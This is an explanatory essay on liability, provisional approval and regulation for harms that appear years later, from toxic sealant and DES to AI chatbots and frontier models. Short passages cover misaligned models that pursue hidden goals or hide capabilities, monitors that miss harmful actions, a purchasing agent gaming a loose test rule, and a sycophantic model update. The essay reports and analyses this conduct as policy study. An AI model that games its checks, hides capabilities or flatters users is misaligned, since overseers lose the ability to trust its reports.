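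Critics also say that precaution leads governments to regulate harmless things. The European Environment Agency reviewed 88 alleged false alarms for its 2013 report and found only four in which a government had regulated a risk that turned out not to be real: the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Most of the others were real risks, were still in dispute, had never led to regulation, or involved a trade-off between two risks. The harm from the four was mainly economic, but the swine flu campaign also caused some deaths.

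The agency concludes that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The count shows that critics had used many bad examples, but it can't show how often precaution is mistaken, because the 88 cases were a collection of complaints, not a sample of all precautionary rules. Some of the disputed cases may yet turn out to be false alarms. Proposition 65 probably produced another. In 2018 a judge decided that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms during roasting. A year later the state exempted coffee because the evidence didn't show that drinking it causes cancer.

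### No data, no order

The building firm can forbid its agent to order any sealant that hasn't had an ageing test, without waiting for a new law. This gives manufacturers a reason to run the test. One firm that does 40 jobs a week won't persuade many of them, but a developer that sells the same agent to 1,000 firms could if it built in the same rule. REACH might not be enough here because it has so far exempted polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up most sealants, from registration.

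If the manufacturer's chemist has written a memo about the breakdown, the firm should ask for the memo as well as the test results. Otherwise the manufacturer could submit a test that looks for every gas except the one in the memo. The rule works well if a feasible test would reveal the harm and the firm specifies the test method. If the firm doesn't specify the method, an agent still rewarded for price and setting time would learn to pick products with the weakest acceptable test.

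If the sealant breaks down through a reaction that no chemist has described, and the ageing test doesn't trigger that reaction, the manufacturer can honestly meet every requirement and still sell a toxic product. Passing the test may also make the harm harder to stop later. Once there is official evidence that the product is safe, anyone who becomes suspicious in year five will have to prove that it is dangerous while the air in every flat is still clean.

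## Liability for injuries that appear decades later

A sealant can meet every official requirement and still make people ill. The manufacturer may be more careful from the start if it expects the law to make it pay for that harm. Courts use two main rules. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under the *negligence rule*, it pays only if it took less care than it should have.

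A regulator has to decide in advance which precautions are worth their cost, while a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm after it happens. In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2005) counts this as an important advantage of strict liability when companies know more about their products than the state does. Strict liability could also help with unforeseen harms, because a court can set damages for an illness that no regulator predicted.

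The threat of liability is weaker if a company may never have to pay. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) gives two reasons it might not: it may be unable to pay in full, or it may never be sued. People may not know that an odourless chemical harmed them, may be unable to trace the harm to a company, or may each have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Long delays make all these problems worse.

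Courts could compensate for lawsuits that are never filed by raising the damages in the cases they hear. If only one harm in four leads to payment, quadrupling the damages makes the company's average payment equal to the harm it causes. But this works only if the company can pay the quadrupled damages, and many companies don't have enough money to cover even the original harm.

### A payment thirty years away

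In the earlier testing example, a product earns 100, a test costs 5, and there is a 20% chance of a hazard. A maker that tests the product and sells it only if it is safe earns 75 on average. Suppose a maker that sells a hazardous product untested has a 50% chance of losing in court and paying damages of 1,000. A maker that skips the test then expects to pay 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 100 in damages. If the injuries appear immediately, these damages cancel the 100 the product earns, so testing is clearly better.

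If the injuries take t years to appear and the maker discounts future costs at 7% a year, the expected payment is worth only 100 / 1.07ᵗ today.

| Years until injury | Expected payment, in today's terms | Average earnings without testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 44 | 56 |
| 20 | 26 | 74 |
| 30 | 13 | 87 |
| 40 | 7 | 93 |

Testing stops being profitable when the delay is longer than about 20 years, though it may still be worthwhile for society. At a discount rate of 3%, a harm of 1,000 in 30 years counts as 412 today, which is above the 125 at which testing was worthwhile in the original example.

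With the sealant's twelve-year delay, testing still pays, but only if the maker's chance of losing in court is above 28%. The real chance could easily be lower, since tenants would have to connect their headaches to the sealant around the bath and then find out who made it.

A court could cancel the effect of the delay by adding interest from the date of sale. At 7%, damages of 1,000 would grow to about 7,600 after 30 years. Courts don't normally do this, because the injured person had lost nothing until the injury appeared.

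### Companies that can't pay

A company is *judgment-proof* if it can't pay for the harm it has caused because it is bankrupt, has closed or has too few assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this weakens a company's incentive to prevent harm. A company with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a liability of $100,000 than one of $30,000, since it loses everything in either case. It also has little reason to buy full insurance, because 70% of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. In the testing example, a maker that could pay less than 250 would skip the test even if the injuries were immediate.

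The negligence rule handles this problem better. Suppose a precaution costs 30 and cuts the chance of an accident that does 1,000 of harm from 10% to 5%. Under strict liability, a company with assets of 400 expects to lose 40 if it does nothing and 30 + 20 = 50 if it takes the precaution, so it does nothing. Under the negligence rule, the company isn't liable if it takes the precaution, so it spends 30 to avoid an expected loss of 40. For slow harms, though, a court has to work out decades later what a careful company would have done at the time.

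Owners can also limit their losses by moving dangerous work into a small, separate company. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Other things also encouraged small companies in those years, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Asbestos lawsuits bankrupted even large companies. Johns-Manville, the biggest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,500 lawsuits against it and many more expected. An article from that year in the magazine *Regulation*, which the Cato Institute now publishes, attributes this to the long delay between exposure and illness. Workers who breathed the dust in the 1930s and 1940s fell ill 20 to 40 years later, when the law and medical knowledge had changed radically. Companies couldn't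 have predicted the later legal rules, but the danger was already known, since the British study of 1930 had found asbestosis in two-thirds of long-serving workers.

Johns-Manville's bankruptcy led to a new way of compensating people who would fall ill later. The company put money and shares into a trust that handles all claims, including future ones. Congress wrote this approach into law in 1994 and required courts to appoint someone to represent future claimants. By 2011, about 100 companies had gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos, and 60 trusts held about $37 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office. However, the trusts can pay out only the money they have, and Johns-Manville's has at times paid as little as 5% of a claim's agreed value.

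In the sealant example, paying $20,000 for each of 25,000 flats would cost $500 million, far more than most building firms own. The law could make a larger company, such as the agent's developer, share the liability, or it could require insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance encourages care if insurers can observe how careful a company is, but discourages it if they can't. A minimum level of assets can shut out small companies whose work is worthwhile.

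Shavell also suggests a tax equal to the expected harm. A company with $100,000 can't pay for an accident that costs $1 million, but it can pay $10,000 in advance for a 1% chance of causing one. A 1% chance of poisoning a flat would mean a tax of $200 for each job, twice what the cheap sealant saves. Because the firm pays at once, neither discounting nor bankruptcy weakens the incentive. But somebody has to estimate the risk beforehand, so the tax can't cover a harm nobody has thought of.

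### Time limits on lawsuits

Two kinds of time limit apply to claims for slow injuries. A *limitation period* often starts when the injured person discovers the injury and its cause, or reasonably should have. An *expiry period*, which American lawyers call a statute of repose, starts when the company sells the product or last does something that could make it liable. Once this period ends, nobody can bring a new claim, even if the injury has not appeared.

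Expiry periods let companies and insurers stop planning for old claims and spare courts from judging old decisions after witnesses have died and records have disappeared. But they can end a claim before anyone knows it exists. In 1987 the electronics company CTS sold a polluted site in North Carolina, and in 2009 nearby landowners learned that their well water contained toxic solvents. State law barred claims brought more than ten years after a company's last relevant act. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that federal pollution law did not override that limit.

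An expiry period also removes the incentive to prevent injuries that appear after it ends. If claims expire after ten years, the expected payment in the table for a twelve-year delay falls from 44 to zero.

### Two hundred possible manufacturers

Judith Sindell developed a bladder tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She couldn't find out which company had made the drug. About 200 companies had sold it, pharmacists used whichever brand they had in stock, and manufacturers kept no records of who took it. Of the other DES claims that courts had decided, all but two had failed because the women couldn't identify the manufacturer.

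In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California found a way round this. The judges started from a 1948 case in which two hunters fired carelessly and one of them hit a man in the eye. Since nobody knew whose shot it was, each hunter had to pay unless he could prove that it wasn't his. Applying that rule to the drug companies seemed unfair, because it was possible that none of the five still in the case had made the pills. By four votes to three, the judges decided that a woman could sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could show that it hadn't made the pills. In 1985, the same court decided that suing one company with 10% of sales was not enough.

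Over many cases, this rule makes each company pay for roughly the harm it caused. Suppose a company sold 30% of the DES and 1,000 women each win $1 million. The company pays each woman $300,000, or $300 million in total, which is what it would owe if the 300 women it injured could identify it. Under the usual rule that a claim must be more likely than not to be true, the company would pay nothing, while a company with 60% of the market would pay for all 1,000 injuries.

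The majority reasoned that careless companies should bear the cost rather than an innocent victim, and that selling a drug with delayed effects had helped make proof unavailable. Justice Richardson dissented, objecting that a company could have to pay even when it probably had nothing to do with the injury. His objection applies to any single case, so the rule is fairest when many people sue.

In 1988 the Supreme Court of California decided that each DES maker owes only its own share of the damages, so women cannot collect the shares owed by companies that have closed. It also refused to hold drug companies strictly liable for defective designs, which protects them from paying for injuries caused by dangers nobody could have known about.

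Dividing damages by market share suited DES because all the companies sold the same chemical. It would also suit a sealant that several manufacturers made using the same formula. It suits AI less well because models differ, and a developer with a safer chatbot would pay too much.

### The EU's new product law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Member countries must put it into national law by the same date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the developer as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety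 that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Several rules make this easier to prove. If a tenant's claim is plausible, a court can order the sealant manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, which would include the chemist's memo about the breakdown. The court presumes that the product is defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once the tenant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any injury typical of that defect. If scientific or technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the tenant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

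The duty to hand over evidence covers only what a company still has. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for a minimum of only six months, which is far too short for an injury that appears twelve years later.

An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market. If the person couldn't sue in that time because the injury was slow to appear, the limit is 25 years. Most DES cancers would fall within that limit, but a typical mesothelioma, which appears after about 40 years, would not.

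This extension may not cover injuries from the sealant. The product takes twelve years to break down, but residents may fall ill within weeks of breathing the gas. The longer period applies when "the latency of a personal injury" caused the delay, and the manufacturer could argue that the product's slow breakdown caused it instead. If a court agreed, the claims would have expired two years before anyone was exposed. Claims for damaged property expire after ten years in any case.

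A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the *development risk defence*. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. The defence would fail if the manufacturer's chemist had described the reaction in a memo or if a feasible ageing test would have revealed the breakdown. Countries can remove the defence for particular kinds of product or keep existing laws that exclude it. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the 1985 law.

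The tenants would find it harder to win against the developer of the purchasing agent. They might succeed if the agent chose the sealant despite a published warning, but an agent is probably not defective for choosing a sealant that everyone believed was safe.

If the responsible companies are bankrupt or have closed, the directive allows countries to set up compensation funds, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to. It also makes it easier to find someone to sue, because importers can be liable for products from outside the EU, and an injured person can claim the full amount from any one liable company.

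### An injury from a chatbot

Suppose a 14-year-old starts using a companion chatbot every day in 2027, gradually withdraws from other people, and at 29 is diagnosed with a lasting anxiety disorder. The directive covers psychological injury if doctors recognise and certify it. But it doesn't treat information as a product, so the developer would probably argue that the harm came from the content of the conversations. The user would have a stronger claim if they blamed the design, for example a feature that discouraged ending a conversation.

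The claim comes 15 years after the first use, so it depends on medical evidence that the disorder was slow to emerge. A substantial modification, including one that results from an AI system's continued learning, counts as a new product and starts a new expiry period, while smaller updates don't. A substantially modified version from 2035 would therefore still be within its ten years in 2042, but the user would have to show that this version, rather than the 2027 one, caused the disorder.

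Causation is probably the hardest part. Suppose 1,000 users in a large group would have developed the disorder anyway, and the chatbot raises the number to 1,200. Each patient has a one-in-six chance of being among the extra 200. It would be hard to call the chatbot a likely cause of any particular case, so all 1,200 might lose their lawsuits. Under Shavell's version of proportional liability, each would receive a sixth of their damages, and the developer would pay for the equivalent of 200 cases. This approach requires a good estimate of the increase, which would take years of data on similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

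The development risk defence is weaker for AI than for sealant. A manufacturer loses control of a tube of sealant when the tube is sold, but under the directive, software stays under the developer's control for as long as the developer can update it. If researchers discover in 2035 that the feature harms teenagers, a developer that keeps the feature can't easily rely on what people knew in 2027. The wording leaves some room for argument, because the defence refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period of control.

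Other slow harms from AI fall outside the directive. A doctor whose diagnostic skill declines cannot claim for lost income, because the directive excludes purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI, but abandoned the proposal in 2025.

### American lawsuits and bills

In the United States, state courts and legislatures make most of the law on defective products. The best-known AI cases involve harms that appeared quickly. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots for months, killed himself. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The EU draws a similar line between software and information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so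 no higher court reviewed the ruling.

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, while it faced this and other lawsuits. Politicians and regulators were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason. The case shows how much easier it is to sue over a harm that appears quickly. The company still existed, the conversations were on record, and the family sued within a year.

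A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. A Californian building firm therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that its agent chose the sealant on its own. But the tenants would still have to prove that the firm was at fault.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over unsafe designs and missing warnings. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, as long as the developers publish information about how the models work. Supporters would have to reintroduce either bill if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

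### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, who also favours compulsory insurance, proposed in 2024 that courts should make AI developers pay for risking catastrophes that have not happened. No developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe afterwards, but a smaller accident, which the developer can pay for, may reveal that it took such a risk. In these cases, Weil wants courts to add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, even if the developer was not malicious or reckless.

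Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm beyond what its developer and insurers could pay. The expected unpaid harm is $100 million. If the developer can expect two near misses of the same kind, each should cost it an extra $50 million. The developer then has a reason to reduce the risk even though a catastrophe would bankrupt it.

These damages would be hard to set because nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of something unprecedented. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, damages based on the lower figure would be ten times too low. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. In the United States, the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and a near miss may have injured hardly anyone, so there may be little compensation on which to base an award.

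The proposal could make companies pay earlier for slow harms. Suppose the sealant in one overheated boiler room breaks down after three years and makes a caretaker ill. Ordinarily, a court would award compensation for the caretaker's losses, perhaps a few thousand dollars. Under Weil's approach, applied to sealant, the court could also charge the manufacturer for the risk to the other flats, while the company still exists and nine years before most of the residents would breathe the gas. The caretaker's illness might also reveal a reaction that no chemist had described. However, if the sealant stays intact everywhere until year twelve, a court would have no near miss to punish before the residents are exposed.

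## Approval that can be withdrawn

A regulator who can't yet tell whether a sealant is safe could approve it for a few buildings, monitor them, and extend or withdraw the approval as evidence arrives. Medicines regulators already work partly this way, as do AI companies that try an update on a small group of users and restore the old version if something goes wrong. Two economic models help explain when provisional approval works and why slow harms weaken it.

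### Three thresholds

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models a product that is either good or bad for society. Nobody knows which, and evidence arrives gradually. Before the product goes on sale, the firm pays for tests. Afterwards, people's experience with it provides more evidence at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm for as long as it stays on the market.

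The best policy uses three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. To use invented figures, a regulator might abandon the product if that probability falls to 30% during testing, approve it at 90%, and withdraw it if the probability later drops to 50%. In the model, a firm left to itself would start selling at once and never stop, because it earns the same whether or not the product is harmful.

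Henry and colleagues compare three ways to correct this. Under liability, the firm pays damages for as long as a harmful product is on sale. Under withdrawal regulation, the firm can launch the product when it likes, but the regulator removes it once the evidence against it is strong enough. Under authorisation, the regulator controls both the launch and the withdrawal.

If the firm receives the whole benefit of a good product, it is enough to make it pay for the whole harm of a bad one, because it then faces the same gains and losses as society. But some products also benefit people who don't pay for them, as a vaccine does by slowing an epidemic. Full liability would then make the firm give up on testing too early and withdraw the product too soon. When these wider benefits are large, the researchers recommend authorisation without liability, and lower thresholds for both approval and withdrawal,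 so that the firm still has a reason to develop the product. When they are small, liability should accompany authorisation.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial. If there is a trial, the regulator uses its results to decide between public release and withdrawal.

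### A slow rollout

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a promising technology that might turn out to be disastrous. Each sector can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology proves to have very harmful uses, some sectors can switch back and others can't. For example, schools that depend on language models might be unable to give them up even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

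In this model, no news is good news. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever happen, and let λ be the rate at which it would arrive if so. While nothing goes wrong, μ falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05 a year, so a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After twelve years without a disaster, μ falls to about 12%, and after forty, to about 3%.

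A sector should switch when its immediate gain is greater than

μ × λ × η × (the loss if it can't switch back)

where η is the probability of being stuck. The sectors that could do least harm therefore switch first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of all sectors would be stuck and that the yearly harm would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60.

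A more powerful technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage when people misuse it, and that damage keeps growing in the sectors that can't switch back. By the formula, the faster technology should start spreading sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but take longer to reach the riskiest sectors. In sectors where the possible harm is smaller than the benefit, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

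In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until enough time has passed without a disaster.

### What a long delay does to both models

Both models depend on harm appearing early enough to affect the decision, and on people being able to stop or undo it once they know. The toxic sealant's harm appears too late to affect the decision, and by then people can't stop or undo it.

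Suppose a regulator approves a product when it is 90% confident the product is good, or odds of nine to one, and withdraws approval if its confidence falls below 50%. If the product is bad and each year of use produces enough complaints to halve the odds, they fall to 4.5, 2.25, 1.13 and then 0.56, so the regulator withdraws approval after four years. If the harm can't appear for twelve years, the odds should stay at nine to one until then, and the regulator withdraws approval in year sixteen.

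A regulator who doesn't know about the delay will do worse, because they will take the years without complaints as evidence that the product is safe. If each of those years doubles the odds of safety, the odds reach almost 37,000 to one by year twelve. It would then take sixteen years of complaints to bring them below even, so the product would stay on sale for 28 years. Real regulators would probably change their minds sooner, but they would still be far too confident when the complaints began.

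Acemoglu and Lensman's formula has the same weakness. It assumes that a disaster could happen in any year, including the first. If nothing can go wrong before year twelve, twelve years without a disaster leave μ at 20%. They also assume that evidence arrives equally fast no matter how few sectors adopt the technology. That is reasonable for a misuse that researchers can recognise without widespread adoption, but nobody can learn how a sealant behaves in real walls without installing it there.

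The size of a trial is difficult to choose, because a small one exposes fewer people to any harm but is likely to miss rare ones. If a new sealant made people ill in one flat in 1,000, a trial in 1% of the firm's jobs, or about 250 flats, would have only a 22% chance of revealing even one case.

Fast growth also makes a safety record look longer than it is. If the number of units sold doubles every year, only about one in 4,000 is at least twelve years old. A company could truthfully report millions of uses without a complaint, even though almost all were too recent to have caused one.

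Withdrawal also does less good when harm is slow. In the main model of Henry and colleagues, the harm stops when the product leaves the market. They also consider harm from a single event, after which, they note, "the harm is already done". Withdrawing the sealant in year twelve would still leave about 25,000 treated flats, most of them not yet toxic. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become known only after they start and which are costly to undo. They find that in some circumstances a regulator should promise in advance never to reopen the decision. If the harm is slow, such a promise would give up the only chance to act on evidence.

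### How long drug problems take to appear

Medicines have the longest record of provisional approval. The main trials behind an FDA approval usually include fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge. If none of 1,000 patients has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. A six-month trial also provides no direct evidence about reactions that begin later.

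Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues studied all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (*JAMA*, 2017). Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% had at least one serious safety event, defined as a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the FDA's strongest kind) or a special safety announcement. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

Two newer studies examined cancer drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed drugs that the FDA had approved early based on indicators such as tumour shrinkage. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues, 2025) examined drugs that had been on sale for at least ten years.

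| Drugs | Share with a later safety problem | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 222 new medicines approved 2001–2010 | 32% | First event at a median of 4.2 years |
| 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | 69% | First action at a median of 2.2 years |
| 37 targeted cancer drugs on sale for at least ten years | 95% | 81% had a new warning after five years or more, 24% after more than ten |

The shares aren't comparable because the two cancer studies also counted ordinary warnings. The median of 2.2 years is probably too low, since some of those drugs had been on sale for less than five years and their later problems had not yet appeared.

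Each of these times includes delays other than the harm's own latency. A warning in year eleven may concern a reaction that takes two weeks to develop but is so rare that doctors needed a decade to recognise it. Companies also often get approval for additional uses, so new kinds of patient start taking a drug years after its launch. This hardly matters for provisional approval, because patients face the risk until somebody identifies it, whatever caused the delay.

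Requiring follow-up safety studies seems to help find problems. Mooghali and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 drugs whose makers had to run follow-up studies with safety analyses later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. But the FDA may have required these studies for drugs it already had doubts about.

Regulators seldom withdraw approval. Only three of Downing's 222 medicines left the market for safety reasons. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counts 166 drugs removed from the US market since 1955. The FDA banned 78 of them, and manufacturers stopped selling the other 88, often for commercial reasons. The FDA usually adds a warning and lets doctors decide. That makes sense for a drug that helps most patients, but it relies on someone weighing the risk again for each patient, and a tenant has no similar chance to decline a sealant that is already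 in the wall.

Harms can also continue to emerge many years after a drug is approved. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study which estimated that a new drug has a 20% chance of a boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years, and that half of new boxed warnings come within the first seven years. Stefanovski and colleagues found that new warnings became less frequent as drugs aged. A long record is therefore some evidence of safety, provided it covers people who have taken the drug for a long time.

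### What AI developers have to show

Some developers now write something like a *safety case* before releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this approach to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately and lists its own weak points. A shorter predecessor, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, concluded that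 the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

Numbered claims suit provisional approval because people can see which conclusions to reconsider when a claim turns out to be wrong. A safety case for the toxic sealant would have to include the claim that the ageing test triggers every reaction that matters. An unknown reaction would make that claim false, but if the claim is written down, a chemist at least knows what to try to disprove.

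After release, the main duties in law are to monitor and report:

- *The EU.* Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must collect data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. They must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and member governments both backed new dates in 2026: December 2027 for uses listed in the law, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Separate duties to track and report serious incidents have applied to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026.
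- *California.* SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists China and South Korea as the only other places with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. The White House commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026 add no legal duty because they are voluntary.

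These rules would do little about the sealant. An AI agent that buys building materials probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Thousands of flats that turn toxic one by one are not a single incident, and nobody foresaw the harm. The reporting deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident, so they speed up the response but don't shorten the delay before the harm appears.

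A reporting system can still help with slow harms if it accepts reports about dangers as well as injuries. Wei and Heim distinguish four stages: a hazard, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss, and harm. A laboratory that finds an unstable ingredient in year three could report the hazard nine years before anyone breathes the gas.

People are more likely to report problems if they don't expect punishment. American pilots and other aviation workers send safety reports to NASA, which can't fine them, rather than to the aviation regulator. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for a narrow group of severe AI harms and voluntary ones for the rest, so that minor complaints don't overwhelm the system. But a voluntary system for minor harms would have to keep its records for decades, because a slow harm may look minor in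 each report.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legal requirements for developers of the most advanced models, including a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for their own AI research. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait.

The wait is meant to stop AI systems from building better AI systems faster than people can follow. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used an existing forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise badly inadequate.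 Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei's waiting period is one of the few concrete ones proposed for AI, so comparing it with how long harms took to appear in known cases is useful, even though he did not design it to reveal slow harms.

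| Event | Time from release, approval or first exposure | Multiple of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the fault in its sycophantic GPT-4o update | about 3 days | 0.03 |
| First safety action on a cancer drug with accelerated approval | 2.2 years | 9 |
| First serious safety event for a new medicine | 4.2 years | 17 |
| The sealant turns toxic | 12 years | 49 |
| Cancer in the daughters of women who took DES | about 20 years | 81 |
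| Mesothelioma from asbestos | about 40 years | 162 |

Ninety days is plenty of time to catch a fault that people can see in a model's answers. It would also leave time for tests that can reveal some slow harms early, as the ten-week ageing test does, but simply watching the model for 90 days would reveal almost none of them. Extending the wait to the typical delay for a medicine would mean holding back a model for more than four years, by which time most developers would have retired it.

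### No harm seen and harm ruled out

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

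How far a clean record limits the possible rate of harm depends on how much the monitor can detect. Suppose a monitor checks a million of a model's actions and finds nothing harmful. If it would catch every harmful action, the true rate is very probably below three in a million. If it would catch only one in ten, the rate could be as high as 30 in a million. For a harm that takes twelve years to appear, a million clean results before then would set no limit on the rate.

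Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of safeguards or training. That conclusion doesn't carry over to a more capable model, so an approval based on it should expire when the next model is more capable, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR had much more access when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

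A company has a conflict of interest when it is responsible for withdrawing its own approval. It sets the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and loses money if the model has. Outside reviewers reduce this problem, but readers may be unable to check their reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

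### Acting before anyone sees harm

In 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on advanced AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait for observed harm before they act. Evidence can also come from experiments, simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to make a system fail. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

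The paper gives two further reasons to start early. Some harms may be irreversible, and early choices are hard to change later, as the history of the internet shows. The paper also recommends policies that produce evidence, such as public reporting by developers, protection for whistleblowers, independent testing and a system for reporting harm after release. It doesn't endorse any particular law, and it acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

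Opponents of early regulation doubt that governments can predict harms well enough. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the position of Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who favours "permissionless innovation". On this view, governments should enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards, and otherwise let companies experiment. Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness similarly urged the EU to focus on closing its innovation gap.

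Furman, in *Regulating AI*, cites estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth. A rule that delayed adoption by a year would leave output roughly 0.1 to 1 percent lower for as long as that growth lasted. Mistaken rules can also survive for decades. *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI* gives the example of America's environmental review law of 1970, whose drawbacks, it argues, were obvious almost from the start.

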